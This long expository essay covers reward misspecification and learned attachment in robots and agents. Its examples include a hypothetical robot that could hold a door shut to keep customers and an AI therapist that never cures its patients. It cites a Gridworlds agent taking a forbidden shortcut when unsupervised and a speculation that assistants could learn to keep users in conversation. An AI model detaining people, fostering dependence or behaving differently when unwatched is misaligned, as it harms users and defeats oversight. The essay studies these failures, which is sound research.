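A shop robot can't help a customer who isn't there, so presence is a means to doing its job. The bonus β rewards presence in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses the mistake of treating instrumental goals, which people want for what they lead to, as terminal goals, which people want for their own sake.

The central example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward and has a small chance ε at each step of moving to the instrumental goal. Each step there gives a reward of −1, and the agent can stay or move to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state for another long wait. Performance is measured by the average reward per step, without discounting.

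With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on averages 0.97 per step. If a faulty reward gives 1 instead of −1 for the instrumental goal but is otherwise correct, moving on averages 0.99 per step, while staying at that goal forever earns 1. An error that is tiny compared with the prize of 100 therefore makes the agent stay, and its true average reward falls to −1, the worst possible result.

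In a longer version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that if the faulty reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, the agent stays there exactly when the reward for staying exceeds εM/(1 + ε), where M is the prize. If chances at the prize come about a hundred steps apart (ε ≈ 0.01), a reward of one per cent of the prize is enough.

The main theorem concerns a more systematic error, in which the faulty reward blends each state's true reward with its value. Instrumental goals have high value because of what usually follows them, so blending makes them look rewarding in themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small share of value in the blend produces the worst result in their example if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a blend of 10% value and 90% reward, the proof requires M above 900 and ε below 1/30.

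The same error can arise even when nobody writes a bonus into the reward. Developers often learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, assuming that people judge only what happens in each clip. But people also prefer clips that end in promising situations. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when each clip shows a single step, the method then learns the value of each state instead of its reward. If raters favour conversations in which the user is still taking part, because help usually follows, a system trained on their choices could acquire an unintended reward for presence.

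Their hypothetical AI therapist comes close to this. It treats obsessive-compulsive disorder by having patients resist a compulsion for gradually longer periods. Under its learned reward, the therapist earns credit for each short success, but a cured patient stops coming, so the best policy may be to repeat the short exercises indefinitely and never build up to a cure.

Actual cases come from games and simulations. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of going on to the key. A simulated cyclist, rewarded for moving closer to its goal, circled the goal without reaching it. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of blending to be too strict for real settings.

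They name two conditions that make an environment sensitive to the error, and a quiet shop meets both. The agent can reach the rewarding state only rarely, because after finishing a job it must wait for another customer. It can also often occupy a state with high value but little true reward, in which a customer is still waiting. The error does less harm in a busy shop. If each step in the common state had an even chance of leading to a customer, the bonus would have to exceed 33 for a prize of 100.

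The three-state example leaves out customers who walk away. If they leave with a chance of 0.2 per step, as before, and ε is back at 0.01, the bonus needed to make the robot stall rises from about 1 to about 26. If the robot can hold the door shut, a bonus of 1 is enough again.

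## How attachment to particular people or groups can be learned

The shop robot would hold the door shut on any customer, because its presence reward is the same for everybody. But reinforcement learning teaches an agent to value whatever predicts reward. An agent that can tell people apart will usually learn to value some more than others, because some predict more reward.

### From a general reward to a preferred person

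Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, share the flat from the first example, and the robot recognises their faces. When the robot approaches Anna, she usually stops to talk, which earns it a presence reward of 1. Ben usually walks on, which earns it nothing. The robot keeps an estimate V for each person and corrects it after every encounter:

V ← V + α(r − V)

This is the Q-learning update without the term for later states. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a first rewarded encounter raises V from 0 to 0.1 and a second raises it to 0.19. An unrewarded encounter then lowers it to 0.171. If Anna stops 80 per cent of the time and Ben 40 per cent, the estimates average 0.52 for her and 0.26 for him after ten encounters with each. With more encounters, they level off near 0.8 and 0.4. When both are at home, a robot that follows the higher estimate goes to Anna.

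Value also spreads to whatever predicts Anna's arrival. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sound of her voice one step before she appears is worth 0.72. If she always sits in the same chair, the chair gains value too, and a robot with poor face recognition might learn to wait beside the chair rather than follow her.

So far the robot only prefers the more rewarding person. Attachment requires a preference that only past dealings can explain. Suppose Ben starts to stop as often as Anna. A robot that always follows the higher estimate never updates its estimate for Ben, because it no longer approaches him. If it picks a person at random one time in ten, it approaches Ben in 5 per cent of its choices. Its estimate for him then takes about 200 choices to rise from 0.4 to 0.66, which is seven weeks at four choices a day. During that time the robot prefers Anna to Ben only because of its past dealings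 with them, since he is now just as rewarding.

### A simulated infant and three caregivers

Zhou, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Infant’s Decision Tradeoffs Between Attachment and Exploration Using Reinforcement Learning Models*, simulated an infant that learns how far to stray from its caregiver. Its world is a row of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and the caregiver never leaves cell 0. At each step the infant moves left, moves right or stays put. It is either happy or upset, and its reward depends on its mood and its position:

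- A happy infant earns 0.1 per step in cell 1, 0.2 in cell 2 and so on, up to 0.9 in cell 9. In cell 0 it earns nothing.
- An upset infant loses 0.3 per step in any cell from 1 to 9.
- An upset infant in cell 0 receives 1 if the caregiver comforts it, 0 if the caregiver ignores it and −1 if the caregiver punishes it. Comfort also makes it happy again.

The infant's chance of becoming upset rises with distance from the caregiver, from 1 to 9 per cent per step. Once upset, it has a 4 per cent chance per step of recovering by itself. The infant learned by Q-learning in episodes of 500 steps. The manuscript's text gives 10,000 episodes, but its figures cover 20,000.

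| Caregiver | Response to an upset infant | Infant's average cell after training | Total reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Always comforts | About 5 | About 150 |
| Punishing | Always punishes | 7 or 8 | About 0 |
| Inconsistent | Comforts half the time, otherwise ignores | 4 or 5 | About 150 |

With the consistent caregiver, the infant moved back and forth between cell 0 and cell 6, probably returning when it was upset. Zhou and colleagues compare this with secure attachment, in which a child explores freely and comes back for comfort. With the punishing caregiver, the infant stayed around cell 8 and was upset most of the time. They compare this with avoidant attachment.

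Punishment explains why the second infant kept away from cell 0. The caregiver can't reach cell 2 or cell 8, so the exploration rewards explain why the infant settled in cell 8 rather than cell 2. An infant that stays in cell k and never seeks comfort earns an average of 0.1k/(4 + k) per step, which increases with k. The infant's distance from the caregiver is therefore a poor measure of how strongly it avoids the caregiver.

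Real children often respond to harsh treatment differently from the simulated infant. *Attachment* (2025), a theoretical paper on how children come to seek their caregivers, cites research by Crittenden on preschool children whose caregivers mistreated them. Some of the children kept the attachment going by looking after the caregiver, and others by obeying compulsively. A small child can't survive without a caregiver, whereas the simulated infant recovers by itself and needs no food.

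With the inconsistent caregiver, the simulated infant behaved much as it did with the consistent one. It did not develop the expected third classic pattern, resistant attachment, in which infants cling and explore little. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model lacks differences in temperament and stress response, or because resistant infants find inconsistency itself rewarding.

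The reward rules suggest a simpler explanation. If the caregiver makes a new decision at each step, an upset infant in cell 0 waits an average of two steps for comfort instead of one, and it loses only time by waiting there. Once comforted, it has no reason to stay. It also has no reason to expect the caregiver to be gone next time, because the caregiver never moves.

Rewarding presence alone would produce clinging much more easily. The infant with the consistent caregiver received a reward of about 0.3 per step. If it had instead received 1 for every step in cell 0, whatever its mood, it could have gained more reward by never leaving, since even the best cell for exploring gives only 0.9. Rewarding comfort only when the infant is upset works like Bowlby's set point, because a calm infant gains nothing from more contact.

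The simulation shows an agent learning to seek closeness, but it can't show a preference for a particular person. The infant's table of values records only its position and mood, so the caregiver is just a property of cell 0. An infant that learned to return there would do the same if a different caregiver took over. In an earlier study from the same group, *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) trained infant agents with caregivers who responded to pointing in anything from 1 to 99 per cent of episodes. They examined how well each infant learned to predict its surroundings, including the caregiver, but they also didn't test whom it would choose to be near.

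### When comfort makes distress pay

Because comfort earns a reward only when the infant is upset, the rule might also reward the infant for becoming upset, depending on where it is. An infant that becomes upset in cell 1 can step to cell 0 for a reward of 1 and step back for 0.1, earning 1.1 in two steps, while two happy steps in cell 1 would have earned 0.2. Far from the caregiver, becoming upset is a clear loss. From cell 5, the round trip takes ten steps. The infant loses 1.2 on the way in, receives 1 and earns 1.5 on the way out, for a total of 1.3, while ten happy steps in cell 5 would have earned 5.

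The simulated infant can't exploit the gain near cell 0, because it has no action that makes it upset and its risk of becoming upset there is only about 1 per cent per step. An agent that could become upset at will, or merely signal that it was, could sit in cell 0, become upset on one step and collect a reward of 1 for comfort on the next. That would average 0.5 per step, or 250 per episode, well above the 150 that the infant earned by exploring.

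A designer can remove this incentive by rewarding only the change in the agent's well-being, as the designers of the robot Maggie did. An infant would then lose 1 unit of reward when it became upset and regain it when comforted, so the cycle would yield no net reward.

### Artificial fish that prefer their own group

Infants don't always prefer the person who rewards them most, although value learning implies that they should. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Bigelow in which babies of four and five months preferred strangers who responded to them about as reliably as their mothers did, even over strangers who responded more. Familiarity seems to matter as well as reward, and a simulation of fish shows one way reward can produce a preference for the familiar.

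McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) modelled *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* on an experiment in which real zebrafish preferred the colour type they had grown up with, whatever their own colour. The researchers raised four orange artificial fish in one small white tank and four blue ones in another. Each fish saw through a camera on its head and learned to swim by reinforcement learning, with a reward that made no reference to other fish.

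The fish were rewarded only for curiosity. As a fish moved, a neural network predicted what its camera would show next, and the fish earned more reward the less accurate the prediction was. This is nearly the reverse of the reward given to the Pepper robot that had to predict people's reactions correctly. White walls soon become predictable, but other fish keep moving, so a fish could earn the most reward by staying where it could watch them.

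After a million steps, McGraw and colleagues switched off both the reward and the learning. They then tested each fish 1,000 times, placing it between a stationary group of its familiar colour and a similar group of the other colour. On average the fish spent 85.9 per cent of their time near the familiar group, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. All eight preferred the familiar colour, but five spent more than 90 per cent of their time with it and three only 55 to 63 per cent. These figures don't quite agree, because even if the five had spent all their time with the familiar group, the average would have been about 85 per cent. The split between strong and weak preferences matters more than this discrepancy, because the fish had identical learning rules and similar surroundings, and differed only in their random starting weights and individual experiences.

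When McGraw and colleagues put all eight fish in one tank, each stayed closer to those of its own colour. The fish preferred a colour rather than particular individuals, since neither test required them to tell their tankmates apart.

The fish went to the familiar group because their policies still directed them to what had been rewarding during training. Curiosity at the time of the test would, if anything, have favoured the unfamiliar group, because a new colour should be harder to predict. McGraw and colleagues say that learning has to stop for this preference to form, and that a fish that kept learning would keep seeking surprises and probably not develop it, but they did not test this. The preference lasted through the trials because the researchers had frozen the network, so the experiment gives little evidence of how long it would last in an agent that kept learning.

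An earlier paper, *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (Lee, Wood and Wood, 2021), gives better evidence that early company causes the preference. Ten bird-like agents lived in a simulated field with the same kind of curiosity reward, plus a small penalty for movement. The researchers measured the distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour and divided it by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. A score of 1 means random spacing, and a score near 0 means a tight group.

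Agents raised alone largely ignored one another when they met, scoring 1.19, compared with 0.40 for agents raised together. When Lee and colleagues cut the curiosity reward to a tenth of its usual strength, even agents raised together grouped no more than agents moving at random. The same method produced a simple form of imprinting, in which an agent raised with a single moving object came to prefer it to new ones.

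A designer can therefore leave presence out of the reward and still get an agent that seeks company. This requires only that companions are the least predictable things around during training and that learning later stops. People may well be the least predictable things in a quiet home, so a household robot that is trained there with a curiosity reward and then stops learning might end up following the residents. This is an inference from simulated animals, and none of the experiments included people.

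### Robots with a built-in attachment system

Other researchers have written attachment behaviour directly into a robot's control rules. Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues (2012), in *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*, programmed an Aibo robot dog to explore a play mat covered in toys. The robot has an internal variable called arousal, which rises when its memory fails to match what it sees and falls as the scene becomes familiar. Fixed thresholds decide what it does:

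- When arousal is low, the robot turns to find something new.
- At medium levels, it stays still and learns the scene in front of it.
- When arousal stays high, it moves its head about in search of a human face. It also barks at sudden peaks.

Touching the robot or showing it a face lowers its arousal. The robot learns about toys, but its search for people comes from rules its designers wrote. None of this involves a reward in the sense used so far.

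An experimenter either answered every call from the robot or gave it a few strokes at the start and then left it alone. Over ten 10-minute runs of each kind, the average mismatch between what the robot saw and what it remembered was 0.35 when its calls were answered and 0.65 when it was left alone, partly because the neglected robot spent time looking up for a face instead of at the toys.

Hiolle and colleagues then let 21 adult visitors at the Science Museum in London play for three minutes with each of two versions of the robot. In the "needy" version, the effect of comfort wore off quickly, so the robot called more often. In the "independent" version, comfort lasted longer. Visitors rated their enjoyment of the needy robot at 3.85 out of 5, compared with 2.71 for the independent one, and were somewhat more willing to help the needy robot.

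Visitors also rated the needy robot as much more reactive (3.43 against 2.16), so they may have liked its quick responses rather than its demands. Either way, a company that used visitors' ratings to choose between the two robots would have picked the one that asked for more attention.

*Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* (Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero, 2014) describes a later robot that adjusts its own neediness. The robot, a Nao, steps sideways along a table of coloured objects and keeps a running estimate of how reliably people answer its calls. As the estimate rises, comfort wears off sooner and the robot calls more often. In a typical run, the robot became needier while an experimenter answered every call for about two and a half minutes, then shifted towards independence after the experimenter ignored two calls.

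In Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero's robot, each answered call tends to make the next one come sooner, so the robot calls more and more often on a person who always responds, up to a limit set by the designers. This feedback loop can hold a person's attention even though the robot has no reward to maximise. Attachment theory might suggest the opposite response to reliable care, since Ainsworth associated responsive care with infants who explore freely. The researchers defend the design by arguing that a needy robot studies each object for longer, and they regard both styles as useful.

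Neither robot could prefer one person to another, because any detected face provides comfort and the Nao's estimate of responsiveness is a single number that covers whoever is present. Hiolle and colleagues deliberately left out separation distress and fear of strangers because they considered them unnecessary for studying how care affects learning. A matched stranger could have replaced anyone in these experiments, so neither robot would pass Khan and Blagrove's test of selectivity. A press article in The Engineer, *prototype robots mimic infant attachment process*, describes robots from FEELIX GROWING, the European project that partly funded the Aibo work, as programmed to become particularly attached to one individual. The Aibo and Nao designs have no mechanism for this, although a separate estimate of responsiveness for each recognised face would be a first step.

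Most other models in this line also focus on attachment styles. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero describe simulations by Petters in which an infant agent approaches its carer when a variable called anxiety is high. By varying the carer's sensitivity, Petters obtained patterns resembling Ainsworth's categories. *Validating a Cortisol-Inspired Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes an avoidant and an anxious profile for the child-sized robot iCub, and a plan for the robot to infer its partner's attachment style and adapt to it. The designers chose these profiles rather than having the robot learn them by interacting with people.

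Many simulations already reproduce attachment patterns, so *Beyond Anxiety and Avoidance* (2026), which proposes a model of adult romantic attachment, does not count another one as an achievement. It argues that such a model should be judged by whether its variables can be measured repeatedly in people and whether they add to what simpler measures reveal. For artificial agents, a comparable test would be whether the model predicts which of two familiar, equally available people a robot approaches.

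### Why a preferred person's departure costs more

In none of these experiments could a learning agent stop a companion from leaving. The simulated caregiver stayed in cell 0, and the groups of fish in the choice test stayed where the researchers had put them. People could walk away from the Aibo and the Nao, which could only call or look for them. The experiments therefore did not test whether an agent would resist separation, but extending the calculation for the shop robot can show how a learned preference would affect such resistance.

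In the flat example, Anna's company now earns the robot a reward of 0.8 per step and Ben's earns it 0.4. Anna leaves with probability 0.2 after each step, and γ is 0.9. If nobody else is at home, her company is worth 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9, when she is free to go, and 8 when she can't leave. The robot would therefore accept a penalty of up to about 5.1 to stop her from leaving.

If Ben is always at home, the robot can turn to him after Anna leaves. His company is worth 4, so the value of leaving Anna free rises to 5.4, and the robot would give up at most 2.6 to keep her, half as much as it would without Ben. If the robot valued Ben as highly as Anna, it would give up nothing to keep her, because it would lose nothing when she left.

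An agent with a plain presence reward thus has no reason to detain one person while another is sure to stay. Once it has learned to value one of them more, it has a reason to detain that person, and it can keep that reason even after the facts behind it have changed. If Ben has become equally good company but the robot still relies on its old estimate of him, it would give up as much as 2.6 in reward to keep Anna at home and gain nothing by it.

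## Whether the learned preference carries over to new people and situations

A household robot will meet people and situations that its training didn't include, such as visitors, Anna with shorter hair, or a new flat. With the plain presence reward, the robot should take to strangers easily, because h is 1 for anybody the detector registers. This helps explain why the gaze robot could follow real people after training only on simulated ones. A preference for Anna is harder to carry over, because it depends on what the robot has learned to recognise her by.

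### Three places where it can fail

Generalisation can break down in the detector, in the learned value or in the policy:

- The detector can miss people or misidentify them. If everyone in its training pictures was upright, it may not register Anna when she has fallen and is lying on the floor.
- The learned value can attach to the wrong feature. The robot may wait beside Anna's usual armchair while she is in the garden.
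- The policy can follow people where following does harm. The robot may recognise Anna perfectly well and stay right behind her while she carries a pan of boiling water.

These failures need different fixes. Training on more varied pictures of people might help the robot notice the fall, but it would not help with the boiling water.

The example of the fall is hypothetical, but image classifiers have made similar mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes several. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which every wolf was in snow, and it then labelled any animal in snow a wolf. A classifier for skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Both classifiers relied on a feature that had accompanied the right answer during training. A person detector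 could rely on upright posture or indoor lighting in the same way.

### Chicks and simulated agents raised with one object

The best measurements of what a learned preference attaches to come from an experiment on imprinting. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared newborn chicks with simulated agents raised in virtual copies of the chicks' chamber. Each chick hatched in darkness and spent its first week in a chamber with no objects except a virtual one, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen.

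The researchers raised 312 agents, each for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Like the artificial fish, the agents received rewards for novelty rather than for the object's presence. The researchers froze each agent's weights before testing it.

One test offered a choice between the familiar object and a blank screen. A harder test showed the familiar object on one screen, usually from a new angle, and a different object of the same size and colour on the other. The different object appeared from the angle the animal or agent was used to. On most trials, the different object was therefore more similar, pixel by pixel, to what the animal or agent had grown up seeing.

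| | Chicks | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object rather than the blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |
| Individuals that preferred the different object with the familiar look | Not reported | 21% |

Even the 5 per cent may be an overestimate. Pak and colleagues used a 5 per cent significance threshold for the chicks. If they used the same one for the agents, a few per cent of agents with no preference would have passed by chance.

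The 21 per cent matter most for an agent that is supposed to value people. These agents had learned to prefer a particular view of the object rather than the object itself. A household robot with the same fault might leave Anna when her back is turned and go to a visitor sitting in her usual pose. It would look devoted to her in the setting where it was trained. To find out what the robot values, a tester would have to separate Anna from her usual appearance and surroundings.

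Pak and colleagues suspect that this failure came from the parts of the agent that handle memory and decisions, rather than from its vision. Earlier work had shown that similar visual networks could learn to recognise objects from new angles in these same chambers. If they are right, the agents may have been able to tell the two objects apart but learned to value the wrong thing. However, they did not check what these agents' visual networks had learned.

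The results also varied widely between agents. With one of the three novelty rewards, agents spent an average of 67 per cent of their time near the familiar object, and with another they spent 50 per cent, which indicates no preference. Like the fish, agents with the same design and surroundings developed different preferences. Good behaviour in one trained robot is therefore weak evidence about another robot of the same design that learned separately. A manufacturer could avoid this variation by copying one trained network into every robot, but then every robot would share the network's faults.

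An object on a screen is a poor substitute for a person in several ways. It doesn't respond to the agent, and the agents only saw it from a narrow range of angles. A robot at home would see Anna from all sides and hear her voice, which should make it easier to learn that the front and back views belong to the same person. But the white chamber held nothing else that the agents could mistake for the object, whereas a home is full of chairs, coats and routines associated with a particular person. Rewarding presence would also reinforce closeness directly, so more than 37 per cent of agents would probably learn to seek it. We can therefore infer little about robots and people from the percentages, but they do show that an agent can reliably seek something out without having learned to recognise it in a new position.

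### Which features acquire the value

Whether the armchair or Anna's face gains more value depends partly on what the robot learned before. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then retrained copies on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, testing 276 pairs that included colours and shapes no agent had trained on.

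The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, then correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after retraining, even when the second goal didn't have them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

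Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal's value to a fixed level and divides the increase among the features present, with larger shares for those the network learns easily.

The model can be applied to the two residents of the flat. Suppose the robot trains first with Anna in the armchair and then with Ben in it, that the fixed level is 4, and that it learns all features equally easily:

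| | Armchair | Anna's face | Ben's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training with Anna | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After retraining with Ben | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When Ben first sits down, the armchair already supplies 2 of the 4 points, so the armchair and his face share only the remaining 2. Even after retraining on Ben, the robot values Anna more when both are standing. With her one-point lead in the model, the robot chooses Anna 73 per cent of the time when it goes to one of them. Worse, it values the empty armchair more than either person standing up.

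The armchair's lead is the more reliable prediction. If the robot's training alternated between Anna and Ben, the model would give the armchair about 2.7 and each face about 1.3, so the preference for Anna would disappear but the armchair would still rank first. Brown and Young found that a version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices nearly as well as the full model, which suggests that order usually has a modest effect. They used one kind of network, in mazes, and trained each agent only once.

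### An agent that followed the wrong partner

An agent can also recognise its companion and still follow it at the wrong time. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained an agent in a simulated landscape to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It earned 1 for each correct sphere and lost 1 for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order had a 1 in 12 chance of being right. Part of the time, the agent could see a partner, a scripted bot that knew the order. The agent earned nothing for staying near its partner.

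The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route once the partner had disappeared. This skill carried over well to new partners. Although the agent had trained only with bots, it could also follow recordings of a human player. These recordings came from only one person, a member of the research team. The agent could still succeed by following a bot with 50 per cent noise in its movements, although its training had included no noisy partners.

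Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose new partner always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and was penalized repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually have ended with a total reward of 0 or 1. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent even repeated a wrong route after the partner had gone.

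Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though its training reward was correct. They contrast it with a loss of competence. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, where it achieved nothing useful but lost little reward. Following the wrong partner was worse because the agent was good at it, and it would have collected penalties faster if it had been better at crossing the terrain.

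The training made this outcome likely. The partner had nearly always been right, so following the partner earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order. The agent had almost never lost reward while following, so it had no reason to learn what to do when that happened. It couldn't learn from the penalties during the test either, because its weights no longer changed. The penalties were just another input, and training hadn't given the agent a useful response to them.

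Bhoopchand and colleagues also kept the agent dependent on its partner, because they wanted an agent that learns from others. In a small world with fixed difficulty, an earlier version first learned to follow its partner, then to remember the order, and finally to work out the order by itself. The researchers kept the main agent from reaching that last stage by making the tasks harder whenever it did well. They don't report whether the independent version would have abandoned a bad partner.

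The agent had a good internal signal for its partner's presence, but its policy used that signal badly. During training, the agent also had to predict where its partner was, and without this extra exercise it failed to learn the task. Bhoopchand and colleagues later found a unit in its network whose activity showed whether the partner was present.

This agent had no presence reward and followed only because following led to the spheres. A presence reward would make a bad partner harder to leave. If the agent reached a wrong sphere every ten steps, a presence reward of 0.1 per step would cancel the penalties, and the agent would earn as much by following the bad partner as by standing still alone. With a larger presence reward, it would earn more by following, even if it had learned to notice its losses.

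### Whether wider training solves the problem

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the agent with bad partners as well as good ones. Shah and colleagues tried a similar remedy in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run to the end, and it usually ignored a coin placed in the middle. Varying the coin's position within only the last fifth of the level was enough to teach the agent to go to the coin wherever it was.

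Agents need more varied training for some tasks than for others. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* with a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese. In one set of mazes the cheese usually lay on a dish, much as Anna usually sits in her armchair. The researchers varied the share of training mazes in which the cheese was away from the dish. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the cheese if about 1 per cent of mazes separated the two. The figure was about 10 per cent in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in a harder game with keys and chests.

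Below those levels, the mistake lowers the average score too little for training to correct it reliably. Suppose the best possible score in each maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the dish in one maze in 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the dish then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.001 of the best possible, it can leave the mouse still making this mistake.

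Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with a method that estimates the agent's regret in each maze, meaning the gap between its score and the best possible score, and trains more often on mazes where the gap is large. A mouse that goes to the dish has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on these rare mazes more often. The most advanced version of the method worked in all three games even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

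But that version used a program to calculate the best possible score exactly, which nobody could do for life in a household. In the game with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when the researchers estimated the best score from the agent's own experience. If training contained no separating mazes, the method could succeed only if it could create some. A designer would need to foresee, or be able to simulate, whatever might separate Anna from her armchair. Shah and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with wider training, because countless features of the world stay fixed while an agent learns.

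Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare situations, which is true of a reward for cheese but not of a reward for presence. When Anna carries the boiling pan, a robot right behind her still receives its full reward, while one that backs out of detection range loses some. Training that targets large shortfalls in reward would therefore discourage backing away. More of this training could remove the robot's preference for the armchair but also make it follow Anna more persistently when it should keep its distance.

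### Whether larger models solve the problem

None of these experiments compared small and large models given the same training, so they don't test directly whether size helps. One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows that size alone doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for two unknown numbers and then did a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the result only after the user had answered. Its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values, but its behaviour fitted a different goal, to ask the user at least one question first. The result was an unnecessary exchange with a person, though Gopher is now an old model and the example involved prompting rather than reward.

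Evidence about rewarded traits in recent language models includes ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of the word in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that when the company compared answers to the same problem, the reward for this personality tended to favour those that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

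The company had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread beyond it. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so the remaining third came from elsewhere. Still, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. OpenAI searched the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Engadget quotes the company's explanation that later training can spread or reinforce a habit once it has been rewarded.

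This is a company's account of its own product, and it concerns a verbal habit rather than a preference for people. It still shows that a newer model can pick up a trait that developers rewarded in only one mode of an older model. If a company rewarded a companion personality for keeping users in conversation, an assistant that was never meant to do this could pick up that habit in the same way.

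## What happens to the learned behaviour when the person leaves

If Anna praises the household robot for tidying, she rewards its work rather than her own presence, but she can only do this while she is at home. When she goes out, a robot rewarded for her presence has a reason to look for her, while one that works for praise loses its reason to tidy and may stop if it keeps learning.

### An agent that stopped when its caregiver left

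*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studies this loss in a simulation that models how children keep the values their parents taught them. The learner receives a reward from its surroundings, R_e, and a social reward from a caregiver, R_s. Its total reward is R_e + P·R_s, where P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. The caregiver has no body in the simulation and acts only by giving rewards.

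The learner moves around a grid of 5 by 5 cells with a green square and three obstacles, all placed at random. It can turn on the spot or go forward, and an episode lasts 20 steps. When it reaches the green square, the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 and a new grid appears. Each move forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and the surroundings provide no other reward. With a caregiver throughout, the learner improved to nearly the best possible score. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes and the learner kept learning, its performance quickly fell to zero.

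The penalty for moving explains why. A route with four moves forward earns 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 while the caregiver is there. Once the caregiver has left, the same route loses 0.18, while turning on the spot loses nothing. The agent did what its new reward favoured, so its behaviour doesn't show that it had forgotten the way to the square.

An agent can also learn from the start to behave differently when nobody is watching. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a grid in which a shortcut to the goal crosses a yellow tile. In half the episodes, a supervisor is present and stepping on the tile reduces the agent's reward by 30. In the other half, the supervisor is absent and there is no penalty. The agent can see whether the supervisor is present. Both of the learning algorithms they tested took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

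One way to preserve good behaviour is to stop learning when the supervisor leaves. Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, trained an agent in a similar grid with the supervisor always there, using the preferences of a programmed "parent" instead of a reward. Unsupervised actions produced no learning signal. When they removed the supervisor, the agent never took the short cut in 100 trials. Its policy was still the best one in 96 of them, and it ran into a wall in the other four. But an agent that learns nothing while alone can't adapt to anything new, and a household robot may be alone for much of the day.

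### A learned substitute for the caregiver

The ordinary learner in the green-square task treats missing praise as a reward of zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reward is merely unobserved. When a human supervisor leaves, the task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The agent therefore needs to estimate the rewards it can't see.

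Rong and Kleiman-Weiner do this with a second neural network:

1. While the caregiver is there, the agent stores the social rewards it receives, together with the situations and actions that earned them.
2. The network learns to predict the reward from the situation and the action. Most steps earn nothing, so the researchers balance the training examples to include enough rewarded ones.
3. After the caregiver leaves, the network's prediction, R_i, takes the place of the social reward, and the policy goes on learning from it.

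The agent's total reward is now

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

With this substitute, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

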